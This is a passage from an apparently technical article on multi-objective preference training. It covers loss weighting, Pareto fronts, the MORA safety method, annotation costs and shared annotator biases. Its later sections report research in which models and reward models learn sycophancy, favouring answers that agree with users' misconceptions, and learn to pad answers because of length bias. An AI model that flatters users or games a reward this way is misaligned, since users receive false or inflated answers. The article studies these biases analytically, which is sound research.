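When the harmlessness margin reaches 3, the helpfulness margin is only 0.9. After nine times as much training, the helpfulness margin also reaches 3, and the harmlessness margin reaches 5.3. The model then gives both labels a probability above 95%, despite the ninefold difference in weight.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs showed no clear relation to them. Byrd and Lipton also took a majority vote over nine random starts for each of 17 weightings. On an average test image, 82% of the weightings gave the same answer,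 compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. Changing the weights therefore affected the predictions about as little as changing the random start. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached consistent results.

Removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set changed the final classifier, and reweighting the rest did not undo the change. The limit therefore applies to weighting examples and to sampling the same examples repeatedly, but not to selecting which examples to train on.

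Earlier theory explains why the weights stop mattering. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analysed fixed weights, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to weights that change during training. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared-error loss. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights affect the multiples, but only one reachable set of parameters fits every example, so training that fits the data ends with the same parameters whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks.

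DPO uses a logistic loss, for which the parameters grow without bound. For linear models with this loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the parameters converge to the same direction whatever the weights, as long as the weights converge to positive values. Their results cover methods that raise the weight of the worst group by a multiplicative rule, as AutoMixAlign does for datasets. But AutoMixAlign also clips its losses, which can set a pair's effective weight to zero, so the theorems don't directly apply to it.

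The main reply is that developers rarely train long enough to reach this limit. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the results took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilise, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Preference training is often just as short, so the weights should still affect the model when it ends.

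Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weights can balance learning early in training. They trained a network on 100 images of each of two handwritten digits and 10 images of each of two others. Without weights, it learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of the same task, weighted and unweighted training ended at the same solution. A developer who finds good weights for a short run therefore can't assume that they will have the same effect in a longer one.

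Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can also preserve the effect of weighting the data. Zhai and colleagues proved that it has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. In a test on six images, the weighted and unweighted models ended up the same under a weak penalty but differed under one a hundred times as strong. Byrd and Lipton consider this a practical problem, because the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty. They also found that dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not restore the effect.

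Evidence from language models supports the reply. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that a 2-billion-parameter model learned mathematics well with weights on whole examples but struggled with weights on individual tokens. Liu and Yan's results on GSM8K also changed greatly with the weight given to conflicting pairs. However, larger models seem to respond less to loss weights, as *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

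Weights can permanently determine which preference a model learns when labels on the same pair contradict each other. No model can fit both labels, so the best margin remains log(w/(1 − w)) however long training lasts. On compatible pairs, weights mainly affect what the model learns first.

### Can a weighted sum reach the whole Pareto front?

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, argue that fixed weights cannot reach balanced solutions in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) made the same point about training one network for several tasks.

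Three responses to one prompt show the problem:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

No response beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weight w on helpfulness, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C always scores 4. Either A or B scores at least 5 at every w, so C never has the highest score.

However, a language model can choose randomly between responses. If it writes A half the time and B half the time, it averages 5 on both objectives and beats C, so C is not on the front of average rewards. More generally, if a model follows one distribution of responses with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, its average rewards combine in the same proportions. Any point on the straight line between two attainable results is then attainable too, so the set of attainable results is convex.

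*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the corresponding theorem for reinforcement learning with randomised policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with K objectives, mixing at most K deterministic policies is enough to reach an optimal balance. In the example, one policy always writes A and the other always writes B.

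Every point on the front of a convex set is optimal for some choice of weights, so the claim about missing regions fails for a model that can produce any distribution of responses. But the weights may not single out one point. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two have a weighted score of 5. The penalty in RLHF for moving away from the reference model breaks the tie. If C is ignored and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model keeps the even split at w = 0.5. At w = 0.51, A's share rises to 55% if β is 1 and to 88% if β is 0.1. Every balance is possible, but with a weak penalty, a tiny change in the weights can greatly change the balance.

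A more serious objection is that the developer may not want to optimise averages. A model that gives dangerous instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages 5 on both objectives, yet many developers would prefer one that always gives C. No weighted sum of the two averages can express this preference. Multiplying the two scores for each response, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, can, because A and B then score 0 and C scores 16.

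The convexity argument also assumes that the model can represent every mixture, which a small network may not be able to do. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks in which several tasks share a hidden layer. If the layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks compete for it. The attainable results then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced point where the surfaces meet can be one that no weighted sum reaches.

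Hu and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden unit on three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in robot arms, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered near the corners and along some edges of the Pareto front, where the network did well on only one or two tasks. Two methods that adjust the combination of gradients at each training step found balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

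Language models are much larger than this network, and in the same theory the problem disappears once the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks. The network can then do as well as possible on all tasks at once, so any positive weights lead to the same point. Randomly choosing between two trained networks also makes the set of attainable results convex. The theory leaves open what happens between these extremes and in nonlinear networks, so it shows that a finite model can miss parts of the front, but not that language models do.

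Experiments on larger networks favour simple weighting. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports that specialised optimisers did no better than ordinary training on weighted losses across a range of language and vision tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that a plain sum of the losses performed as well as or better than specialised optimisers, provided training included standard regularisation. Hu and colleagues consider these findings valuable but note that no theory yet explains them.

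The evidence from preference training is similar. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on four UltraFeedback objectives (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following). They scored the model by its win rate minus its loss rate against the dataset's best answers. Their method beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on each objective, but this was a mild test because the four objectives often favour the same response. In their two-parameter demonstration, equal weights reached the same optimum as their method but took 1,201 steps instead of 265.

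Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that weighted losses can miss steps that would improve both objectives. They also prove that their own method settles only at critical points of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. The method may still settle at a better critical point than weighting does, or take a better route to one.

A weighted sum can fail for reasons other than the shape of the front. In the artificial problem that Agnihotri and colleagues used, the best response under a weighted sum moves smoothly from 0.25 to 0 as the weight shifts from the first objective to the second, and is about 0.15 at equal weights. Training on weighted labels still missed large parts of the front, so the labels or the training must have caused the failure.

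### Responses that nobody collected

These arguments all assume a fixed set of responses. Suppose a dataset has two answers to the request about igniting pyrogen, a full calculation and a flat refusal. The DPO margin depends only on the probabilities of these two answers. A third answer, with safety standards and a generic circuit model, does not appear in the loss, so no weight on the pair can directly make it more probable. The model could still learn to write such answers from other prompts, but if it doesn't, someone has to write or sample them.

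Sampling more responses may not be enough to balance safety and helpfulness. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, published in May 2026, describes an experiment that built preference pairs from 16, 32 or 64 model responses to each prompt in a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset. Training on both datasets together gave harmless answers more than 99% of the time at all three sample sizes, but the helpfulness win rate stayed between 53.0% and 54.4%, compared with 68.3% for training on helpfulness alone. Training on one objective after the other gave helpfulness win rates between 34.4% and 46.4%, below the starting model's 50%.

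The team traces this ceiling to the prompts. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and generating more responses did not improve the distribution. Part of this comes from the scoring, because the judge was told to ignore whether an answer was dangerous. A refusal therefore scores low however well it is worded, and if the whole request is harmful, no safe response can fulfil it.

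The MORA method changes the prompts. It starts with safety prompts on which the model's responses average below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness. Another model combines each prompt with an unrelated harmless request, so a good response can help with the harmless part and decline the other. For each combination, MORA makes four versions of the prompt and samples eight responses to each. It discards any version whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. From the remaining versions, it keeps the one with the largest reward gap between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and these two responses become the preference pair.

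This produced 5,856 pairs, which replaced the pure safety data. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, with UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data. Helpfulness is the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, and harmlessness is the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
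|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on the pooled data | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| MODPO | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| DPO on pairs from newly sampled responses | 94.0 | 70.1 |
| MORA | 96.5 | 79.1 |

MORA has the best result on both objectives. Most of its improvement in harmlessness over ordinary DPO also appears when the model samples new responses to the old prompts, so the new prompts account for at most a small part of it. They contribute more clearly to helpfulness, where MORA scores 9 points higher than the sampling method. In a further test on UltraFeedback, with truthfulness as a third objective and the objectives trained one after another, MORA scored 99.7% for harmlessness, 76.6% for helpfulness and 72.5% for truthfulness, compared with 52.7%, 70.9% and 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

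The benchmarks don't directly test the skill that the new pairs teach, which is separating the harmful and harmless parts of a mixed request. AdvBench contains openly harmful requests, and AlpacaEval contains mostly ordinary ones. The same safety classifier helped select the training pairs and graded the final answers, which could inflate the harmlessness score. The results also don't include a test of over-refusal. The pyrogen request would remain difficult even for a model that handled mixed requests perfectly, because it is a single question with no separate harmless part to answer.

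## What the labels cost in human work

The methods described so far use existing labels or get them from reward models. A developer who wants new labels from people has to pay for them, and each added objective raises the cost.

### Counting the judgements

If annotators judge each objective separately, the number of judgements is

pairs × objectives × annotators per pair.

With 10,000 pairs, five objectives and three annotators, this makes 150,000 judgements. A sixth objective adds 30,000, even if the developer adds no pairs.

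Using several annotators reduces random error. If each annotator picks the right response 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five is right 90% of the time. Extra annotators don't correct mistakes that all of them make.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human and AI labels, estimates that a human label costs 67 cents when the task is to compare summaries of a Reddit post, with 304 words of text per comparison. The estimate is based on Google Cloud's prices of $90 to $129 per thousand 50-word units, or about 11 cents per unit. At that rate, 150,000 judgements would cost $100,500. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed, needs 76 seconds just to read the text for one judgement. Reading the text for all 150,000 would take about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time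 work for one person.

Chatbot conversations are usually longer than that. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which an average comparison has 2,638 characters of context and two responses of 1,695 characters each, or about 1,000 words in all. At the same price per word, a judgement costs $2.20, and the total rises to about $330,000 and 10,500 hours.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. At $1 each, the 150,000 judgements would cost $150,000. If $10 bought all 15 judgements on a pair, the total would be $100,000.

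Having the same person judge each pair on all five objectives cuts the reading time for the Reddit summaries from 3,200 hours to about 630. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings this way for *HelpSteer2*, and their helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94. They think this is because nearly all the responses were coherent, so accuracy largely determined which ones were helpful. Annotators might also have formed one general impression and let it influence every rating. Either way, the correctness ratings added little information. A developer could first collect ratings for all the objectives on a few hundred pairs, then drop any objective that nearly duplicates another.

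### The work around each judgement

Chalkidis lists several stages of the work besides labelling, including defining the objectives, designing the annotation task, recruiting and training annotators, monitoring their work and filtering the results. Three Nvidia datasets are unusually well documented, the first of which is *HelpSteer* (2023).

| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
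| HelpSteer (2023) | over 37,000 responses | about 200 | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 21,362 responses in 10,681 pairs | about 1,000 | 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | over 6,400 | 3 to 5 |

The guidelines have to cover many small cases. In HelpSteer3, for example, a Japanese answer to a Chinese prompt loses four points, but an English answer loses only two because the user probably understands English. Annotators could use a search engine, but not a language model, to check facts. They rated both responses on five qualities, explained each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, ranked the pair and explained the ranking in 10 to 50 words. They therefore had to write at least 110 words per annotation. The final dataset uses three annotations per pair, which adds up to over 13 million words.

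Annotators also needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Nvidia hired them through two companies, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while Translated's more often called one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier. A developer who changes supplier mid-project should therefore have both suppliers label some of the same pairs.

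Quality is hard to check because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, a preference usually has no true label. Without monitoring, some annotators will save effort by answering at random. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after Nvidia clarified the guidelines and Scale AI removed the work of unreliable annotators, with at least two people reviewing each annotation. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples that still had large disagreements raised it to 0.79.

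Some of this improvement follows automatically from how Nvidia selected the ratings. When the first three annotators disagreed strongly, two more rated the response, and Nvidia kept the three ratings closest to each other. If the five ratings are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, this leaves 1, 2 and 2, so measured agreement rises even though no annotator changed a rating.

About half of all the annotations for HelpSteer2 ended up outside the dataset. The cost formula therefore needs another term:

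judgements to buy = pairs × objectives × annotators per pair / share kept.

HelpSteer2 contains about 320,000 usable ratings (21,362 responses × 5 qualities × 3 annotators), so people must have made roughly 640,000. If half the judgements are also rejected in the earlier example, the buyer needs 300,000, which would cost about $201,000 unless the price already covers the rejected work.

The extra care may have made the labels more useful. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, compared with 73.9 for one trained from the same starting model on Anthropic's set of over 160,000 comparisons. But HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger models, so better labels are only one possible explanation.

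Labels also go out of date. HelpSteer3 annotators had to mark down answers that were outdated as of July 2024, such as one that missed Spain's latest win in football's European Championship. An answer that was right then can be wrong after the next tournament. Nvidia considered earlier datasets less useful for training newer models because stronger models no longer make the mistakes that older pairs compare. If the developer changes the definition of an objective, annotators have to judge the old pairs again. Tuning the mixture needs fewer labels, but someone still has to design the candidate mixtures and read the results, as the Olmo 3 developers did.

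### How much human data developers still buy

Meta used over a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. At 67 cents each, a million comparisons would cost $670,000. Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3, but that total includes both preference data and example answers, so the number of comparisons is unknown.

Some newer models rely heavily on labels that other projects paid for. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, so at least 56% of the mixture had human labels. They left out about 4,000 HelpSteer3 pairs because the annotators' average was a tie, so the work of judging those pairs didn't contribute to the reward model's training.

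Some of the other 36,000 pairs needed no annotator. The developers had one model rewrite a prompt to be slightly off-topic, then a strong model answer the rewritten prompt. That answer was a worse response to the original prompt than a weaker model's direct answer, so the developers knew the label in advance. People still inspected the rewritten prompts. The developers also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work. For mathematics and code, later training used automatic checks of the answers instead of preferences.

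Nobody outside the largest companies knows how many comparisons they buy. Chalkidis found that these companies' public documents give few details about how they select and train annotators, and that recent documents often omit how they collected human feedback. Wang and colleagues noted in the HelpSteer3 paper that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest models.

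In the Substack post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that data labelling costs about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train frontier models, and that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. These figures rest on outside estimates of companies' costs and cover all labelled data, including example answers. They suggest that human work is still a large expense, but don't show how much of the money goes on preference pairs.

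### Replacing annotators with AI

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* puts the cost of an AI label at 6 cents, which includes judging each pair twice with the responses in opposite orders. Lambert's figure for 2026 is less than 1 cent. Paying for three labels per pair and objective is also less useful with AI, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. With one label per pair and objective, the 50,000 labels cost $3,000 at 6 cents each and less than $500 at Lambert's price.

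Liu and colleagues review the research and find that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue. But adding AI labels to human ones doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on human feedback beat the starting model in 74% of comparisons, and a model trained on both kinds of feedback beat it in 71%. When the two trained models were compared directly, the one trained on both kinds won 48% of the time.

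AI labellers can make surprising mistakes. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The question was who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*, with an instruction to give only a short answer. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to the correct answer, LaVern Baker, and 3.25 to a response that named Cher and added an unrelated question about a poem.

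A benchmark can miss such mistakes if AI also helped to label it. ArmoRM, which learned from GPT-4's ratings, scored 90.8 on RewardBench's four main categories, while the HelpSteer2 model, about nine times as large, scored 88.8. But GPT-4 also chose some of RewardBench's correct answers, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

Several AI companies have terms that forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. A commercial developer may therefore have to use a permissively licensed model as the labeller, or pay people to label the data.

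Even when AI does all the labelling, people have to write its instructions and check its work. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a paper on cheaper annotation in online retail, cites a statistical test of whether AI can replace annotators. The test requires some human labels. Suppose a developer checks 400 random pairs for each of five objectives. This estimates the AI's rate of agreement with people to within about five percentage points. With three annotators per pair, the check takes 6,000 judgements, or 4% of the original 150,000, and costs about $4,000. The developer can reuse these labels to test another AI labeller, but a new objective needs its own check.

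### Sending the hard cases to people

A compromise is to have AI label everything and ask people to correct the doubtful cases. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the pairs following general instructions. The developers train a reward model on these labels and use its scores to find pairs that the language model probably labelled wrongly. People relabel those pairs, and the process repeats with the corrected data. *RLTHF* reports that this removes most of the human work and achieves the same quality as full human annotation.

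If people relabelled a tenth of the pairs in the earlier example, they would make 15,000 judgements. At 67 cents each, these would cost about $10,000, and the AI labels would add $3,000 at the 2023 price. The real saving would probably be smaller, because pairs that are hard for an AI labeller often take people longer to judge too.

The main risk is that the AI makes a mistake consistently and the reward model learns it too. The affected pairs then look easy, so annotators never see them. Developers can reduce this risk by also sending annotators a random sample of the pairs that look easy.

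Annotators can also do the detailed labelling on only part of the data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains one reward model on both simple preferences and ratings of separate qualities. The two kinds of data don't need to cover the same responses. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model did better than a 70-billion-parameter baseline trained on the same ratings. If three annotators give an overall preference for all 10,000 pairs and judge the five objectives on only 2,000 of them, they make 60,000 judgements instead of 150,000.

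### Selecting pairs before anyone labels them

Selecting data saves human work only if it happens before labelling, but many methods need the labels first. Preference divergence, for example, can't score a pair without its label. On UltraFeedback, it saved 15 GPU hours, worth $45 at $3 an hour, but discarded about 44,000 labelled pairs. GPT-4 had labelled them cheaply. If people had labelled each pair once, at 67 cents a pair, the discarded labels would have cost almost $30,000.

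Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, report that their method reduces annotation by 42%. It compares the model with an existing set of labelled pairs and generates new responses mainly for prompts where the two disagree. A reward model labels the new responses, so the reduction saves computing, and people still have to label the original set.

The Alignment Data Map can work without labels. For each prompt, GPT-4o writes a reference answer, and the method scores every candidate response by its similarity to that reference. The average score measures quality, and the variance measures how much the responses differ. Lee and colleagues set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance, then kept the half of the remainder with the higher average scores. This left about 33% of the data, made up of prompts whose responses are good and similar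 in quality.

Scoring costs about half a cent per prompt, or $50 for 10,000 prompts. If people then label only a third of the pairs, they make 50,000 judgements instead of 150,000, and the cost falls from $100,500 to about $33,500.

The results depend on the training method. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

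| Training data | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Random 33% | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Selected 33% | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| All | 18.2 | 17.5 |

With DPO, the selected third did almost as well as the full dataset on this benchmark, but somewhat worse on another, Evol-Instruct (42.2% against 46.1%). The SimPO gain is much larger but less certain. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the selected third averaged 16.8% and the full dataset 18.0%. They describe these as SimPO runs, but the numbers match the DPO results, so the SimPO gain may not have been repeated. The SimPO gain also depended on how they scored the responses. Selecting with a reward model's scores gave 27.6%, while selecting with GPT-4's ratings gave 16.3%, slightly below the full dataset.

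They also tested a dataset with human labels. The model trained with DPO on the selected third scored 5.0%, and the one trained on the full dataset scored 4.7%, but the starting model already scored 4.0%. Training made so little difference that this test can't show whether selection preserves the value of human labels.

Lee and colleagues reused existing labels in all these experiments. A developer who bought new ones might save less than two thirds, because the method selects pairs whose responses are similar in quality, which are harder to judge and more likely to end in ties. If each pair needed five annotators instead of three, the selected third would take about 83,000 judgements and the saving would fall to 44%.

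*ActiveUltraFeedback* also selects responses before labelling, but its two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which should be easier to label. The previous approach favours the opposite kind of pair, and a developer could find out which works better for a particular project by labelling a few hundred of each. OGC-DPO also chooses which objective to ask annotators about, although its tests used simulated annotators.

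### Pay and working conditions

The price of a label is a poor guide to what the annotator earns. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI faced wide criticism for outsourcing labelling to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. At $2 an hour, annotators would earn about $6,300 for the 3,200 hours of reading in the earlier example, compared with a listed price of $100,500. The Kenyan workers were doing a different job, and the listed price also has to cover management, checking and profit, but annotators could still receive only a small share of it.

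Information about pay is scarce even for well-documented datasets. Wang and colleagues give no hourly rate for HelpSteer2. They say that Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and that workers can report concerns anonymously. Chalkidis argues that companies' silence about how they collect human feedback raises serious questions about hidden labour.

Harmlessness labels also require someone to read harmful material. Nvidia filtered unsafe tasks out of HelpSteer3 and told annotators to skip any that remained, including a request for bomb ingredients for a novel. This protected the annotators but left the dataset with almost no comparisons between helpful and harmless answers to dangerous requests. A developer who needs those comparisons has to pay other people to read such material or rely on an AI labeller.

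## Biases that annotators share

Labels can contain random error and systematic bias. Random error can favour either response, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic bias shifts labels in the same direction, as when annotators habitually choose the longer answer. Collecting more labels averages out random error but does not reduce systematic bias.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators' preference for length adds 0.4 to the longer one's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer response wins sigmoid(0.4) = 60% of the time instead of 50%. With 1,000 labels, the measured rate will usually fall within 3 percentage points of 60%. With 100,000 labels, it will usually fall within 0.3 points, so collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Majority voting increases the bias. If annotators share it but otherwise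 judge independently, a majority of three picks the longer response 65% of the time and a majority of five picks it 68% of the time.

Collecting more labels can correct for random error, but not for a bias that annotators share. If annotators reverse a fifth of their labels at random, two equally good responses still win half the time each, and a response that should win 80% of its comparisons wins 68%. The gap shrinks, but the better response still wins more often.

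### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced length bias from the labels to the finished model, using three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains answers to open questions, labelled by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations generated by a language model that was told to write better or worse responses. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

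| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT data, annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and the finished model's answers more than doubled in length. Singhal and colleagues traced the increase to how reward models learn. The models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when those predictions were wrong. Because length is easy to learn, it can dominate the scores even if it decides few of the labels.

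Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the judges have for long answers doesn't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model produced even longer text, which the judges preferred only 48% of the time. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model discouraged padding, so the model had to add description to reach the target.

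All these experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Current reward models may have a weaker length bias, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model.

### Confident tone

Annotators can also miss mistakes when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked their errors and rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers estimated the true error rates by checking 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

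Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive outputs. They reported more errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. These error counts show that tone misled people about facts. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but that alone can't show that tone raised the ratings, since a good answer may also sound more assertive.

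Tone also affected the accuracy labels, so asking about accuracy separately doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses paired with the wrong prompt. The annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual. They had been told to judge facts regardless of the request, but their bad overall impression still affected their answers. When a developer mixes helpfulness and honesty data, both sets of labels can therefore favour the same confident mistakes, and increasing the share of honesty data won't remove them.

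### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the annotator's choice from these features. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses.

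The researchers also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote answers that agreed with the user, and the researchers kept the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer may have scored higher partly because it was longer and more detailed, since the bare correction had no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers made similar choices, and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so they probably struggled to tell a good argument from a false one.

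But agreement is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it, in Anthropic's data and two newer sets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

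| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, annotators favoured agreement much more when the factual claim was valid than when the moral claim was wrong. Chatbot Arena had its largest gap on the invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm. This difference is not visible in the overall figures, which are only two points apart for the two datasets. Sharma and colleagues' formula could not detect it either, because it did not separate justified agreement from flattery.

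If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, a model may learn the simple rule that agreeing with users earns a reward, even if the dataset rewards only justified agreement.

### Biases in AI labellers

Labels from a single AI labeller share all of its biases, and its instructions can add more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 3,602 values that AI systems express in real conversations and picked 20, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they trained one 3-billion-parameter model with a judge whose instructions emphasised the value and another with a judge whose instructions suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value raised the rate of unjustified agreement by 2.95 points. The effect is modest for values chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. A developer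 who asks an AI labeller to reward supportive answers should still check how it scores necessary corrections.

How the developer frames the question may also matter. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the verdicts that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave on people's posts about their own conduct. The models were more agreeable or noncommittal when they replied to the writer than when they judged the post independently. The experiment tested answers, not preference labels, but the result suggests that it may help to ask an AI labeller for its own verdict on the user's claim before it compares two replies.

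Telling an AI judge to ignore a bias may not remove it. In their experiments on preference divergence, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to avoid length bias, but it still favoured long answers.

### How selection concentrates a bias

Preference divergence trains small reward models on the labels and keeps the pairs whose labels these models support most strongly. If the models have learned to favour length, they support labels for the longer response more strongly than labels for the shorter one. Selection then removes many of the pairs that could have corrected the bias.

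Suppose the preferred response is longer in 60% of pairs. A scorer adds 0.4 to its support for labels that favor the longer response and subtracts 0.4 from its support for the others. The rest of its support varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer keeps the 30% of pairs with the most support, the preferred response is longer in 80% of them. Summing the scores of three scorers with the same bias but independent random variation raises this to 91%, because the random variation partly cancels while the length bias adds up.

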